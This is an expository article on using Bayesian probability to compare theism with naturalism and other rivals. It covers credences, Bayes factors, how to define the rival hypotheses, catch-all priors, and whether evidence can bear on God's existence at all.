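# Bayesian Reasoning about God and Naturalism: Setting, Revising and Checking Credences

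## What a credence is and how evidence changes it

Bayesian reasoning about God uses probability theory to work out how confident a person should be that God exists, given everything else that person knows. Philosophers of religion use it to compare theism, roughly the view that a God who knows, intends and acts made the world, with rivals such as naturalism, the view that reality is fundamentally without mind or purpose. The method is named after Thomas Bayes (c. 1701–1761), an English Nonconformist minister and mathematician. Its users ask how probable each view was to begin with and how strongly each would lead us to expect the world we find, then combine the two answers by a rule. They are not looking for a proof in either direction. Theists, atheists and agnostics can all accept the rule, but they disagree about the numbers that go into it.

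### Degrees of belief

Everyday talk sorts people into those who believe a thing, those who disbelieve it and those who suspend judgment, which is too coarse for many purposes because it leaves out how strongly people believe. The physicist in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, the opening chapter of a textbook on Bayesian epistemology, believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She trusts her life to the brakes every morning but would not do the same for fusion. When she reads of new difficulties in reactor design, she still believes fusion is viable, but less firmly.

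A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0 is certainty that the proposition is false, 1 is certainty that it is true, and 0.5 is equal confidence in the proposition and its denial. Two members of one congregation may both believe in God, one with a credence of 0.6 and the other with 0.99, and the same bad year may change both credences without making either person stop believing.

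The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three rules for credences over a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. No possibility gets a credence below zero, the credences over the whole list add up to 1, and the credence in any broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. To use invented figures, a person who gives 0.3 to an all-powerful, morally perfect creator and 0.1 to all other sorts of God combined must give 0.4 to there being some God and 0.6 to there being none.

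The traditional argument for obeying the rules of probability concerns betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If her credences guide her bets, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will then have spent $105 to collect $100, whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch Book. The argument has an obvious weakness, since a person may reasonably refuse to bet, and nobody will settle a wager on the existence of God. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered a different defence, which treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false. Whenever credences break the rules, some other set is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. In the example, 0.725 and 0.275 have a smaller total squared error than 0.75 and 0.30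 whether the claim is true or false. This defence works for claims whose truth nobody will ever learn, so it suits the question of God's existence better.

### Changing a credence

In an everyday example with invented numbers, Anna comes home to find the kitchen light on. Her son has a key and sometimes drops in. He came on 20 of her last 100 evenings out and left the light on during 15 of those visits. On 20 of the other 80 evenings, she had left it on herself.

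Before she sees the light, her credence that her son has been there should be 20 in 100, or 0.2. This is her prior, the credence in a hypothesis before she counts a given piece of evidence. The light rules out the 65 evenings on which the kitchen was dark. Her son came on 15 of the remaining 35, so her credence should rise to 15/35, or about 0.43. This is her posterior, the credence after she has counted the evidence. Her credence rises because the light is more probable if her son came (15/20, or 0.75) than if he did not (20/80, or 0.25). Each of these two probabilities is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

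Anna's method is called conditionalization. A person who learns some evidence E, and nothing else, should reduce to zero their credence in every possibility that E excludes and scale up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. The ratios among the surviving possibilities stay the same because E is true in all of them and so gives no reason to favour one over another. The new credence in a hypothesis H therefore equals the old credence in H given E, written P(H|E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). This applies only if E is all the relevant evidence the person has. If Anna also knows that her son is abroad this week, the 100 evenings are no longer the right ones to count.

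People easily confuse P(H|E) with the likelihood P(E|H), but the two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. Of the 2.4 million Americans who died that year, about 1.36 million were 75 or older, so the probability that someone who died was 75 or older was 0.57. But 16.6 million Americans were in that age group, so the probability that one of them died that year was only 0.08. Similarly, even if an orderly universe is highly probable given that God exists, that alone does not determine how probable God's existence is given an orderly universe.

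The link between the two quantities is Bayes' theorem, and it takes only a few lines. The probability that H and E are both true can be reached by two routes:

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E|H), and also P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H|E).

Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

Now write the same line for a rival hypothesis R and divide one line by the other. P(E) appears in both and cancels:

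P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of the two credences after taking the evidence into account. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second is the Bayes factor, the likelihood of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its likelihood on the rival. So posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor. Anna's prior odds were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and her Bayes factor is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Her posterior odds are therefore 3 to 4, which is a credence of 3/7, the same as 15/35.

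Applying the theorem in its plain form to God requires P(E), for instance the probability that a world with this much suffering exists, averaged over every hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. The odds form doesn't require that number, because P(E) cancels. However, odds between H and R convert into credences only if H and R are the only candidates.

The posterior from one piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next. Suppose Anna then notices a mug in the sink. There was a mug on 10 of the 15 evenings when her son came and left the light on, and on 5 of the 20 when she had left it on herself. The new Bayes factor is (10/15) / (5/20) = 8/3, and 3/4 × 8/3 = 2, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that he came. A direct count gives the same odds, 10 evenings to 5. The mug's likelihoods came only from evenings when the light was on. The probability of each new item must be conditional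 on both the hypothesis and the evidence already counted, or the reasoner may count one fact twice. Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts, We Can't Tell Whether God Exists*, puts the evidence about God in the same kind of chain, starting with background facts such as the existence of a life-permitting universe, then the evils in it, then everything else.

### What makes a fact evidence

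On this account, evidence is comparative. E supports H over R when E is more probable if H is true than if R is true, that is, when the Bayes factor is above 1. The larger the factor, the stronger the support. If E is equally probable under both, it doesn't support either over the other, however striking it is.

Evidence supports a view only if it is more probable on that view than on the rival. Suppose a believer points out that some patients recover after their families pray, and that her view makes this 0.9 probable. Some patients would recover without any God, so the naturalist may also put it at 0.9. The factor is then 1, and the odds stay where they were. Or suppose a naturalist observes that most people keep the religion of their parents, and gives this a probability of 0.95 on naturalism. If its probability on theism is 0.8, the factor is about 1.2, which moves even odds to a credence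 of only 0.54 in naturalism. These numbers are illustrations, but people on both sides often make the mistake of considering only how well the evidence fits their own view.

Conversely, a fact that each hypothesis makes very improbable can still be strong evidence. In Climenhaga's illustration, the odds on theism start at 9 to 1 in favour, and the evils we observe have a probability of 1/1000 if God exists and 1/10 if God does not. Both probabilities are low, but the second is a hundred times the first, so the odds on theism fall to 9 to 100, a credence of about 0.08. Only the ratio matters, so likelihoods of 1/100 and 1 would have given the same result.

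When there are more than two hypotheses, evidence can support H over a rival R and still lower the credence in H. For example, H and R might each have a credence of 0.4 and a third hypothesis 0.2, while the evidence has probability 0.2 on H, 0.1 on R and 0.9 on the third (these figures are again invented). The evidence supports H over R by two to one, but the credence in H falls from 0.4 to about 0.27 because the third hypothesis gains at the expense of both. Evidence raises the credence in H only when it is more probable on H than on the denial of H, which includes every alternative. An argument that some evidence supports theism over naturalism therefore does not by itself show that theism has become more probable.

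### Whose probabilities?

A credence, as described so far, is a fact about a person, and philosophers call it a subjective probability. Subjective Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences need only follow the rules above. An atheist with a prior of 0.01 in theism and a believer with a prior of 0.9 can then agree that the same evidence favours theism by a factor of 10, and still end up at about 0.09 and 0.99 without either breaking a rule. Subjective Bayesians respond to such disagreement by saying that, roughly speaking, continued updating will bring people's credences closer to the truth in the long run, as Metcalf reports in *Bayesianism*. This is much more reassuring for coin tosses than for God, because there is one universe and no prospect of a long series of fresh trials. Objective Bayesians add further requirements on priors, such as spreading credence evenly where there is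 no reason to do otherwise, but these requirements are disputed.

An epistemic probability is the credence that a body of evidence makes reasonable, whether or not anyone has it. A juror who is sure the defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face has a high subjective credence in his guilt, but its epistemic probability on the evidence in court may be low.

The debate about God mostly concerns epistemic probabilities. Climenhaga notes that Paul Draper, who argues from suffering against theism, and Peter van Inwagen, who doubts that anyone can tell how probable such suffering is on theism, both use "probability" in this sense. If the probabilities were subjective, van Inwagen could settle his doubt by checking how confident he is. The epistemic sense also makes it easier to assess evidence that everyone already has. Nobody forms a credence in theism and then updates it on discovering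 that there is a universe, because everyone is already certain that there is one. One can still ask how strongly the universe's existence supports theism by comparing how probable a universe is on theism and on naturalism.

The epistemic sense has its own problem, because anyone who uses it must explain what makes a credence reasonable when two careful people weigh the same evidence differently. It is also far from clear that the evidence fixes a single exact number, so a range will often represent the evidence better.

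### A short history

Bayes died in 1761 and left *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* unpublished. His friend Richard Price, also a minister, prepared it for the Royal Society, where it was read on 23 December 1763. The essay addresses a narrower problem than modern uses of the theorem do. It seeks the probability that an event's chance lies between two limits, given how often the event has happened and failed. In his introductory letter, Price connected the result with the argument from the order of nature to "the existence of the Deity". According to Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Price wrote about half of the published text, including every numerical example, and in 1767 he used the calculations openly against David Hume's case for rejecting reports of miracles. Price reasoned that even after a million tides without a failure, there is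 still an appreciable chance that the tide will one day fail. Hume thanked him for his civility, called his treatment "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", and apparently never retracted his own argument. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, thinks it not improbable that Bayes himself had Hume in mind, because the dates fit, but Bayes's surviving papers do not settle the question. Hardly anyone took notice of the essay for more than fifty years afterwards.

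Richard Swinburne's *The Existence of God* (1979, revised in 2004) brought the method to prominence in the philosophy of religion. Swinburne argued that theism is more probable than not. He gave it a fair starting probability because he considered it a simple hypothesis, then added arguments from the universe, its order, consciousness and so on. Golding's review *The Existence of God, 2d ed* explains that Swinburne claimed each argument raises the probability of theism, but none makes it more probable than not by itself. In a passage quoted in The Secular Frontier's *Swinburne's Case for God* (2011), he says that together they make theism "something like as probable as not". He argued that the testimony of religious experience then makes it more probable than not. Draper's 1989 paper on pain and pleasure compared theism with a "hypothesis of indifference", on which no benevolent or malevolent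 non-human person is responsible for the nature or condition of sentient beings on earth. Naturalists can accept this hypothesis, but it also allows for a creator who does not care. Draper argued that the pattern of pain and pleasure we observe is much less surprising on indifference than on theism, because both feelings largely serve survival and reproduction.

### The order of work

When Price calculated how confident a newcomer to the world should be that the sun will return, he left out the first sunrise because it had suggested the question. A hypothesis designed to fit a fact gains no support from fitting it. The same precaution applies to the order in which a person should reason about God and naturalism.

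She first states the rival hypotheses and keeps back some credence for a catch-all, the possibility that none of them is true. She checks that evidence can bear on such hypotheses at all, and sets her starting credences. Next she decides what one would expect a personal God to do, before turning to the facts she might be tempted to explain that way. She then weighs the evidence: suffering, divine hiddenness and consciousness, then the existence of the universe and its fitness for life, then religious experience, miracle reports and trials of prayer. She combines the results in one calculation. Last, she asks whether her credence is calibrated. Calibration ordinarily means that claims she holds at 0.7 turn out true about seven times in ten, but it must mean something else for a question whose answer nobody can look up.

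## Stating the rival hypotheses

To use a fact as evidence, a person has to judge how probable it is on each rival hypothesis, so the hypotheses must be definite enough to allow that judgment. "God exists" and "God does not exist" satisfy the rules for credences, since exactly one of them is true, but neither is definite enough. The second is the less definite because it covers every possibility the first leaves out. Hendricks (2022), in *Axiarchism*, defines theism as the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being exists, and atheism as its denial. Atheism in this sense is compatible with ghosts, angels and demons, and even with a creator who is very powerful, very knowledgeable and very good, but not perfectly so. We therefore can't say how probable a universe with living things is on atheism until we specify which version of atheism we mean.

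Paul Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), describes two mistakes that come from forgetting that theism and naturalism are not the only options. Some writers use "atheism" as another name for naturalism, and then infer from the improbability of naturalism that theism is probable. Theists often act as if refuting naturalism proved that the particular God they believe in exists.

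### Which God?

Atheists make a similar mistake when they refute one sort of God and conclude that there are none. Draper borrows the philosopher Jeanine Diller's distinction between local atheism, which denies one sort of God, and global atheism, which denies every sort. Almost all well-known arguments for atheism support only local atheism. Their usual target is omni-theism, the view that an eternal, non-physical, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect being created the world. Many orthodox Jews, Christians and Muslims worship a God of this kind. If the creator lacks even one of these attributes, omni-theism is false.

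Robin Le Poidevin, a philosopher who defends agnosticism, uses a broader definition, on which theism is true if the universe, love and moral knowledge all ultimately come from a being who meant to bring the universe about. Such a being might not be all-powerful. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, describes a still weaker hypothesis called minimal theism, on which a mind beyond the world designed the universe, but which leaves open whether that mind is good.

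Omni-theism entails minimal theism, but not the reverse. An argument from the order of nature to a designer may raise the probability of minimal theism a great deal and that of omni-theism only a little, if most of the increase goes to hypotheses on which the designer is less than perfect. An argument from suffering may count heavily against omni-theism but hardly at all against a designer who is not assumed to be kind.

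### The rivals

Naturalism is the view that reality is fundamentally without mind or purpose, so minds are late products of it. Draper prefers a more exact hypothesis, source physicalism, on which the physical world existed before the mental world and caused it to exist. This leaves open what minds are made of. A source physicalist may think that thoughts are non-physical and move our limbs, as long as she accepts that there would be no thoughts without earlier physical things. Naturalism goes slightly further because it also denies that the physical world exists for some purpose, which a source physicalist could accept.

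Source idealism is the opposite view, that the mental world came first and caused the physical one. Omni-theism is one version of it, and so is the hypothesis that a committee of lesser minds made the universe. The two "source" views don't cover every possibility, because mind and matter might both have always existed, or something that is neither might have produced both.

Draper's aesthetic deism differs from omni-theism only in the creator's motive. Its creator is eternal, non-physical, all-powerful and all-knowing, but cares more about beauty and interest than about the welfare of creatures. Draper compares this creator to a playwright who wants above all to write an interesting story. Such a being would have reason to make a complex, orderly world with conscious and intelligent creatures in it, much as a morally perfect God would, but would have far less reason to spare them suffering.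 Any difference in what the two hypotheses lead us to expect therefore comes from the motive, so comparing them helps isolate the evidence about God's goodness.

Axiarchism, a less familiar hypothesis, holds that value itself explains why things exist. Parfit (1998), in *Why anything?*, states the simplest form in three claims: it would be best if reality were a certain way, reality is that way, and the first fact explains the second. The philosopher John Leslie, axiarchism's best-known defender, recalls in Closer to Truth's *An interview with John Leslie* that as a young man he wondered whether the ethical need for a good world could itself be "creatively effective", with no creator to act on it. In a theistic form of axiarchism, God exists because it is good that he should, and he then makes everything else. Parfit objects that if God can exist because his existence is good, so can the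 universe, and God is then not needed to create it.

Supporters of axiarchism differ over how much they claim. Hendricks separates generic axiarchism, on which the world exists because it is good, from extreme axiarchism, on which it exists because it is the best possible world. The extreme form is far easier to test and more vulnerable to Parfit's remark, in the second part of his essay in the London Review of Books (1998), that the world seems to contain pointless evils. As Hendricks points out, both forms can be combined with theism or with atheism, so axiarchism is a rival to theism only if one stipulates that the creative principle is impersonal.

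Some hypotheses posit an ultimate reality that is not, or not clearly, a person. The theologian and philosopher John Hick called his "the Real". Howard-Snyder (2016), in *Who or What is God, According to John Hick?*, quotes him as holding that nobody can truly describe it as one or many, person or thing, good or evil, purposive or non-purposive. On Hick's view, people encounter it only through the concepts of their own traditions, some as a personal God such as Allah or Vishnu, others as an impersonal absolute such as Brahman or the Tao. Howard-Snyder argues that nothing could be like this, and that even if something were, it would explain nothing. The second objection matters for a Bayesian even if the first fails, because if we may not say that the Real is good or has purposes, we have no reason to expect it to produce one sort of world over another. Hick does also claim that the Real has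 a "universal presence" which affects human minds. This is the only part of his theory that yields an expectation, and he needs it to explain why religious experience is so widespread and varied.

J. L. Schellenberg's ultimism is more definite. In *God for All Time* he states it as the claim that some reality is ultimate in three ways: its existence is the most fundamental fact about things, nothing could possibly surpass it in value, and creatures can attain their greatest good in relation to it. He says that ultimism is equivalent to a long "either-or" statement made up of every more detailed religious claim that entails it, including traditional theism. Listing ultimism beside theism as an impersonal alternative, as people sometimes do, therefore counts theism twice. The alternative to a personal God is ultimism minus its personal versions.

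### Dividing the possibilities

The fact that God either exists or does not is not, by itself, a reason to start each side at one half. Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, illustrates this with a die. Suppose we know only that it has six sides, numbered from 1 to 6. The next roll will either be a 1 or not, but if we split our belief evenly between these, we give a 1 the same chance as the other five numbers put together. The mistake is to treat "not a 1" as a single outcome. Splitting evenly makes sense only over outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case, and only if we have no reason to think any of them more likely than the others.

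Poston then divides the hypotheses by the kind of power they treat as fundamental. On theism, it is the power of an agent, a single being of limitless intentional power who governs creation for reasons. On impersonal axiarchism, it is not an agent but is still concerned with value. On naturalism, it is neither, and there are only substances and laws without intentions or values. He gives each hypothesis a starting credence of one third, a figure that depends on arguments about priors. The division is useful even to someone who rejects that figure, because it separates hypotheses that would lead us to expect different things.

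Poston counts personal forms of Hinduism as theism, impersonal forms and Taoism as axiarchism, and Theravada and Zen Buddhism as naturalism. Yet Theravada Buddhists traditionally believe that the moral quality of a person's acts shapes later lives, which hardly fits a world whose laws take no account of value. Poston also leaves out polytheism, Hume's suggestion that several lesser deities built the world together, and Zoroastrian dualism, in which a supremely good and powerful God opposes an uncreated evil spirit of limited knowledge. His reason is that each involves unexplained limits, such as a particular number of gods or a particular degree of knowledge. He argues that if we spread our belief evenly over every possible limit, the evil spirit's probability is zero. But a dart has no chance of hitting any exact point chosen in advance, and it still lands somewhere on the board. Similarly,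 each exact degree of power may be vastly improbable even though the existence of some limited god is not.

In *On Richard Swinburne and the Failings of Christian Theistic Evidentialism*, the religion scholar Raphael Lataster (2016) reports raising the same issue when he interviewed Swinburne in Oxford. He asked why Swinburne's case for God considers so few supernatural alternatives. Swinburne replied that scientists never compare a hypothesis with every alternative. They consider the others that are around and ignore the infinitely many that seem contrived. He added that polytheists need many gods where theists need one. Lataster objected that there might be enough alternatives to be more probable together than theism, which Swinburne denied. Lataster is right about the arithmetic, since forty hypotheses, each a tenth as probable as theism, would together be four times as probable. Their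 real disagreement is over how many such hypotheses there are and how probable each is compared with theism.

A usable list might therefore consist of omni-theism; one or more creators with minds but without all the omni-God's perfections; naturalism; axiarchism without a personal God; some other impersonal ultimate reality; and none of these. Le Poidevin's God would span the first two entries. The entries don't overlap, and because the last covers every other possibility, one of them must be true. Someone who cares mainly about one question can merge entries, as long as she remembers that she merged them.

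### More content, lower prior

Adding detail to a hypothesis can never raise its prior, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B|A) is at most 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that source idealism has a prior of 0.4, and that if a mental world came first, the probability that it was a single mind is 0.5. Suppose also that such a mind has a 0.5 probability of being all-powerful, that an all-powerful one has a 0.9 probability of being all-knowing, and that one with both traits has a 0.4 probability of being morally perfect. Multiplying the five numbers gives a prior of 0.036 for something close to omni-theism. Draper argues in this way that the prior of omni-theism is many times lower than that of source idealism.

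The argument depends on how independent the added claims are of the earlier ones, because a claim that follows from earlier ones does not lower the probability of the whole description. Swinburne holds that a being with limitless intentional power would have to be all-knowing and perfectly good, and Poston follows him. If they are right, the last two factors are 1 and the product is 0.1.

Adding content to a hypothesis lowers its prior, but it may also let us predict more from it. If all we know is that some mind came first, we can hardly say whether its world would contain much suffering. If we add that the mind is morally perfect, we have some basis for an estimate. But a sharper prediction helps only if it comes true. If it fails, the added content lowers the hypothesis's likelihood as well as its prior.

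One way to try to get the gain without the loss is to write the evidence into the hypothesis. Donahue examines a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Jason Waller. Physicists have found that life requires several constants of nature to fall within narrow ranges, and defenders of design arguments say that a God would want them to. Critics reply that nobody knows what a God would want. Waller answers by changing the hypothesis from "there is a God" to "there is a God who wanted intelligent life to evolve". He says detectives do the same when they test the hypothesis that Smith murdered Charles rather than the hypothesis that Smith did something at the crime scene.

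The new hypothesis, that God exists and wants life, makes a life-permitting universe certain, assuming that God can do whatever he wants. Donahue replies that this only shifts the difficulty from the likelihood to the prior. The new hypothesis's prior is the probability that God exists multiplied by the probability that God, if he exists, wants life, and if the second probability was unknown before, it is still unknown. Suppose God's existence has a prior of 0.10 and the probability that God would want life is 0.5. The old hypothesis, that God exists, has a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood of 0.5 (if only a God who wanted life would make a universe fit for it). The new one has a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 1. Prior times likelihood is 0.05 for both.

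The detective can still test "Smith murdered Charles" because she has some background knowledge of how often people like Smith, with Smith's motives, commit murder. Whether we have comparable knowledge of what a designer would want is a separate question. Naturalists and theists alike must account for the probability of any detail they add. A naturalist who adds that there are countless universes, so that some were bound to permit life, must multiply the probability of naturalism by the probability of countless universes given naturalism. A theist who adds that God has good reasons, unknown to us, for permitting the evils we see must likewise multiply the probability of theism by the probability of such reasons given theism.

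### What "no God" predicts

The same accounting yields a likelihood for the vague second entry on the original list. Once the denial of theism has been divided into versions H₁, H₂ and so on, the likelihood of evidence E on "not theism" is a weighted average of its likelihoods on the versions:

P(E | not theism) = P(H₁ | not theism) × P(E|H₁) + P(H₂ | not theism) × P(E|H₂) + …

Each weight is that version's share of the credence in "not theism" before E is counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has priors of 0.10 in theism, 0.60 in naturalism and 0.30 in a non-moral designer, such as the God of aesthetic deism. She assigns the following likelihoods to a life-permitting universe.

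| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Naturalism | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Non-moral designer | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The Bayes factor for theism against naturalism is 0.5/0.01 = 50. The factor against "not theism" is much smaller because "not theism" includes the designer hypothesis. Naturalism has two thirds of the 0.90 credence that theism leaves, and the designer hypothesis has one third, so the likelihood under "not theism" is (2/3 × 0.01) + (1/3 × 0.5), or about 0.173. Nearly all of that comes from the designer hypothesis, which explains the universe as well as theism does. The Bayes factor is then 0.5/0.173, or about 2.9. If this person had applied the factor of 50 to her odds of 1 to 9 on theism, she would have ended with a credence of 0.85 in God instead of the correct 0.24.

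Naturalism's likelihood of 0.01 is itself an average over different versions of naturalism. It might come from a credence of 0.98 in a single universe, with a negligible chance of permitting life, and 0.02 in a great many universes, with a chance of one half. Theism also has versions. It is sensible to stop dividing hypotheses when further division would no longer change the likelihoods much. The weights also shift as evidence comes in. If she has already counted the world's suffering, and it favoured the non-moral designer over naturalism, the designer's share must be larger by the time she turns to the constants of nature.

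Draper thinks nobody has done this averaging for atheism as a whole, and that it may be prohibitively difficult. He takes this to support Le Poidevin's agnostic claim that we have no firm basis for judging whether the total evidence favours theism or atheism. But he doesn't think agnosticism follows, because we can sometimes reach a conclusion about theism without the average.

### The catch-all

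The last entry on the list, "none of these", is the catch-all. In 1962 the statistician G. A. Barnard told Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one only if all the possibilities have been included, and that it is "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses" (reprinted on the Error Statistics site in *The “catch-all” factor*, 2015). Listing every hypothesis is harder for religion than for most subjects. Schellenberg thinks our species is so early in its development that it may hardly have begun to explore the possible conceptions of God.

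One response is to leave the catch-all alone and use the odds form of Bayes' theorem to compare named rivals by the ratio of their probabilities. Draper does this in his case against omni-theism, arguing that source physicalism is many times more probable. He compares the two to runners in a race. If omni-theism loses to source physicalism by a wide margin, it is very probably false, even if a third runner is ahead of both. In general, if two hypotheses cannot both be true and one is k times as probable as the other, the less probable one has a credence of at most 1/(k + 1). If k = 9, that limit is 0.1, and the two credences could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.09 and 0.01.

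The ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities can therefore show that one of them is improbable, but it cannot by itself show that either is probable. This limit applies equally to theists and naturalists. A theist who showed that theism was fifty times as probable as naturalism would have established that naturalism's probability is below 0.02, but not that God probably exists.

Anyone who wants an actual credence in God has to reserve some credence for the catch-all. Suppose the person in the earlier illustration sets aside 0.20 and scales her other credences down to 0.08 for theism, 0.48 for naturalism and 0.24 for the non-moral designer. The Bayes factor of theism against naturalism is still 50. But she has no idea how probable a life-permitting universe is if none of her hypotheses is true, because she doesn't know what would be true instead. If that likelihood is 0, the Bayes factor of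 theism against "not theism" is about 3.7, and if it is 1, the factor is about 1.4. Her credence in theism therefore rises from 0.08 to somewhere between 0.11 and 0.24, and she cannot narrow that range without a view about the unknown hypotheses. There is also no rule for choosing to reserve 0.20 rather than 0.02.

The ratio is enough for judging how strongly a single fact favours one view over another, and she can use it without having to guess. For a final credence she needs the reserve, and she should expect to end with a range. She can also use the reserve to give a prior to a new hypothesis. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Doctors who have listed the known causes of a set of symptoms keep "some unknown disease" as their catch-all, and when researchers discover a new disease, the catch-all shrinks to the diseases still unknown. Similarly, someone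 who first hears of aesthetic deism can take its prior out of her reserve and leave the ratio between theism and naturalism unchanged.

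## Checking that evidence can bear on a hypothesis at all

Some people hold that no fact about the world could make God's existence any more or less probable. They may think that "God exists" doesn't state anything, or that God exists necessarily if he exists at all, or that we can say too little about God to expect one sort of world rather than another. If they are right, suffering and the order of nature are beside the point, so a reasoner should settle the matter before choosing any numbers. A fact can count for or against a hypothesis only if four conditions hold:

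1. The hypothesis is true or false.
2. The reasoner's credence in it is neither 0 nor 1.
3. The hypothesis gives the evidence some likelihood, at least roughly.
4. That likelihood differs from the one a rival gives.

Suppose all four conditions hold in an example with invented numbers. Hypothesis H has a credence of 0.40, and its only rival, R, has 0.60. The evidence has a probability of 0.3 given H and 0.1 given R. Multiplying each credence by the matching probability gives 0.12 for H and 0.06 for R, so the credence in H rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.06), or about 0.67.

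If the evidence also had a probability of 0.3 on R, the products would be 0.12 and 0.18, and the credence in H would stay at 0.40. If H did not determine how probable the evidence was, its product would be 0.40 times an unknown number, and the new credence could be anything from 0 to 0.87. If H had started at 1, R would have started at 0, and R's product would be 0 whatever the evidence. If H were an exclamation or a command, such as "Shut the door!", it could not have a credence at all, because credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, and exclamations and commands have no denials.

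Evidence can lower a credence of 0.999999, but not a credence of exactly 1. A believer with a credence of 0.999999 has odds of 999,999 to 1. Evidence that is 900 times as probable on the rival view cuts those odds to about 1,111 to 1, and a second item of the same strength cuts them to about 1.2 to 1, a credence of 0.55. If someone with a credence of 1 learned something her view ruled out completely, Bayes' theorem would give 0 divided by 0. Most people who say they are certain that God exists, or that there is no God, probably mean that they are very confident, so evidence can still change their credences.

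### Whether "God exists" makes a claim

In a 1938 lecture, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined being asked whether he believed in a Judgement Day in the way religious people do. He said it would be "utterly crazy" to answer that there will be no such thing, because the believer never believes the thing that this answer denies. According to OUPblog (2015), the dispute over this view began in 1962, when John Hick objected to Norman Malcolm's account of religious belief at a conference in Princeton. Wittgensteinians regard rational criticism of religion as out of place, and their opponents complain that this puts religion beyond inquiry.

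Law (2026), in *Invoking Wittgenstein in Defence of Religious Belief*, distinguishes five versions of the defence. Only one, non-cognitivism, conflicts with the condition that the hypothesis be true or false. It holds that a person who says "God exists" makes no claim. She may be expressing awe that there is a universe. She may be fixing a standard, as people once used "the standard metre is one metre long" to settle what "one metre" meant rather than to report a measurement. Or, as the theologian Nicholas Lash suggests, she may be making a promise, like a groom who says "I do".

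Most believers don't seem to use the words in any of these ways. As Law points out, many argue from historical evidence that Jesus rose from the dead, and some admit to doubts about it. When atheists cite suffering, many believers answer with reasons God might have for permitting it. None of this makes sense if they have claimed nothing. Promises and standards also depend on assumptions. The groom assumes that there is a bride, and Lash, who pledges himself to "the mystery of God", seems to assume that there is a divine reality to receive the pledge. That assumption is true or false, so a person can have a credence in it.

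A non-cognitivist could reply that believers misunderstand their own words, since they let nothing count against what they say. Law's counterexample is a creationist who lets nothing count against the belief that the universe is about 6,000 years old. The creationist is clearly making a claim, and the problem is that he gives it a credence of 1. Søderstrøm's (2025) *Wittgenstein on the Grammar of Unshakeable Religious Beliefs* challenges the non-cognitivist reading of Wittgenstein's 1938 lecture, and Law takes no position on whether that reading is right.

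A milder view is that believers do make claims, but not scientific ones. Cottingham, in *Wittgenstein vs Dawkins*, describes religion as a search for connection with reality as a whole, with goals such as purifying the self that are "orthogonal to the explanatory goals of science". This is true of much religious life, but evidence can bear on a claim that nobody put forward as an explanation. A man's belief that his wife loves him isn't usually meant to explain her conduct, but her conduct is still evidence for or against it.

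Outsiders may also miss part of what a believer means and still have grounds to reject it. In one of Law's examples, a woman who cannot recognise insults hears a man call Otto by a rude word for a German. If she knows that Otto isn't German, she can still contradict the man. Likewise, a claim with several parts is never more probable than any one of them, so if evidence lowers the probability of the part an atheist understands to 0.1, the probability of the whole is at most 0.1. Critics can also make the mistake of refuting a claim that goes beyond what anyone believes. Searching the clouds and not finding God makes "God exists and sits on a cloud" very improbable, but shows almost nothing about whether God exists.

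### If God exists necessarily

Many theists hold that God could not have failed to exist. Almeida (2022) argues in *Evil is not evidence* that if this is so, no independent evidence can count for or against God's existence. The argument uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. In S5, the system most philosophers accept for the strongest kind of necessity, what is possible or necessary is the same in every world.

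Let G be the claim that there is a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect in every possible world. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that someone's evidence gives G a probability above 0.
2. Impossible claims have probability 0, so G is possible. Some possible world contains a God who exists necessarily.
3. In S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so G is true.
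4. Necessary truths have probability 1 on any evidence, so G has probability 1.

The same steps work for the denial of G, which in S5 is also necessary if it is possible. The probability of G is therefore either 0 or 1, and nothing can change it. If G is true, then every fact entails it, because no fact could hold without it. Earthquakes, genocides and Hume's having once scratched his finger would then all be conclusive evidence for God. But Almeida calls all such evidence trivial, since we would have to know whether God exists before we could tell whether it supported G or its denial. He adds that a credence of 0.5 in G involves a contradiction, which makes agnosticism impossible.

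Theists gain little from this argument. Reed (2025) observes in *Entailment Is Not Evidence* that it rules out apparent design and religious experience as evidence for God, along with suffering as evidence against him. Almeida does not think a weaker logic helps either, since in S4, for example, the slightest evidence against God would guarantee that he does not exist.

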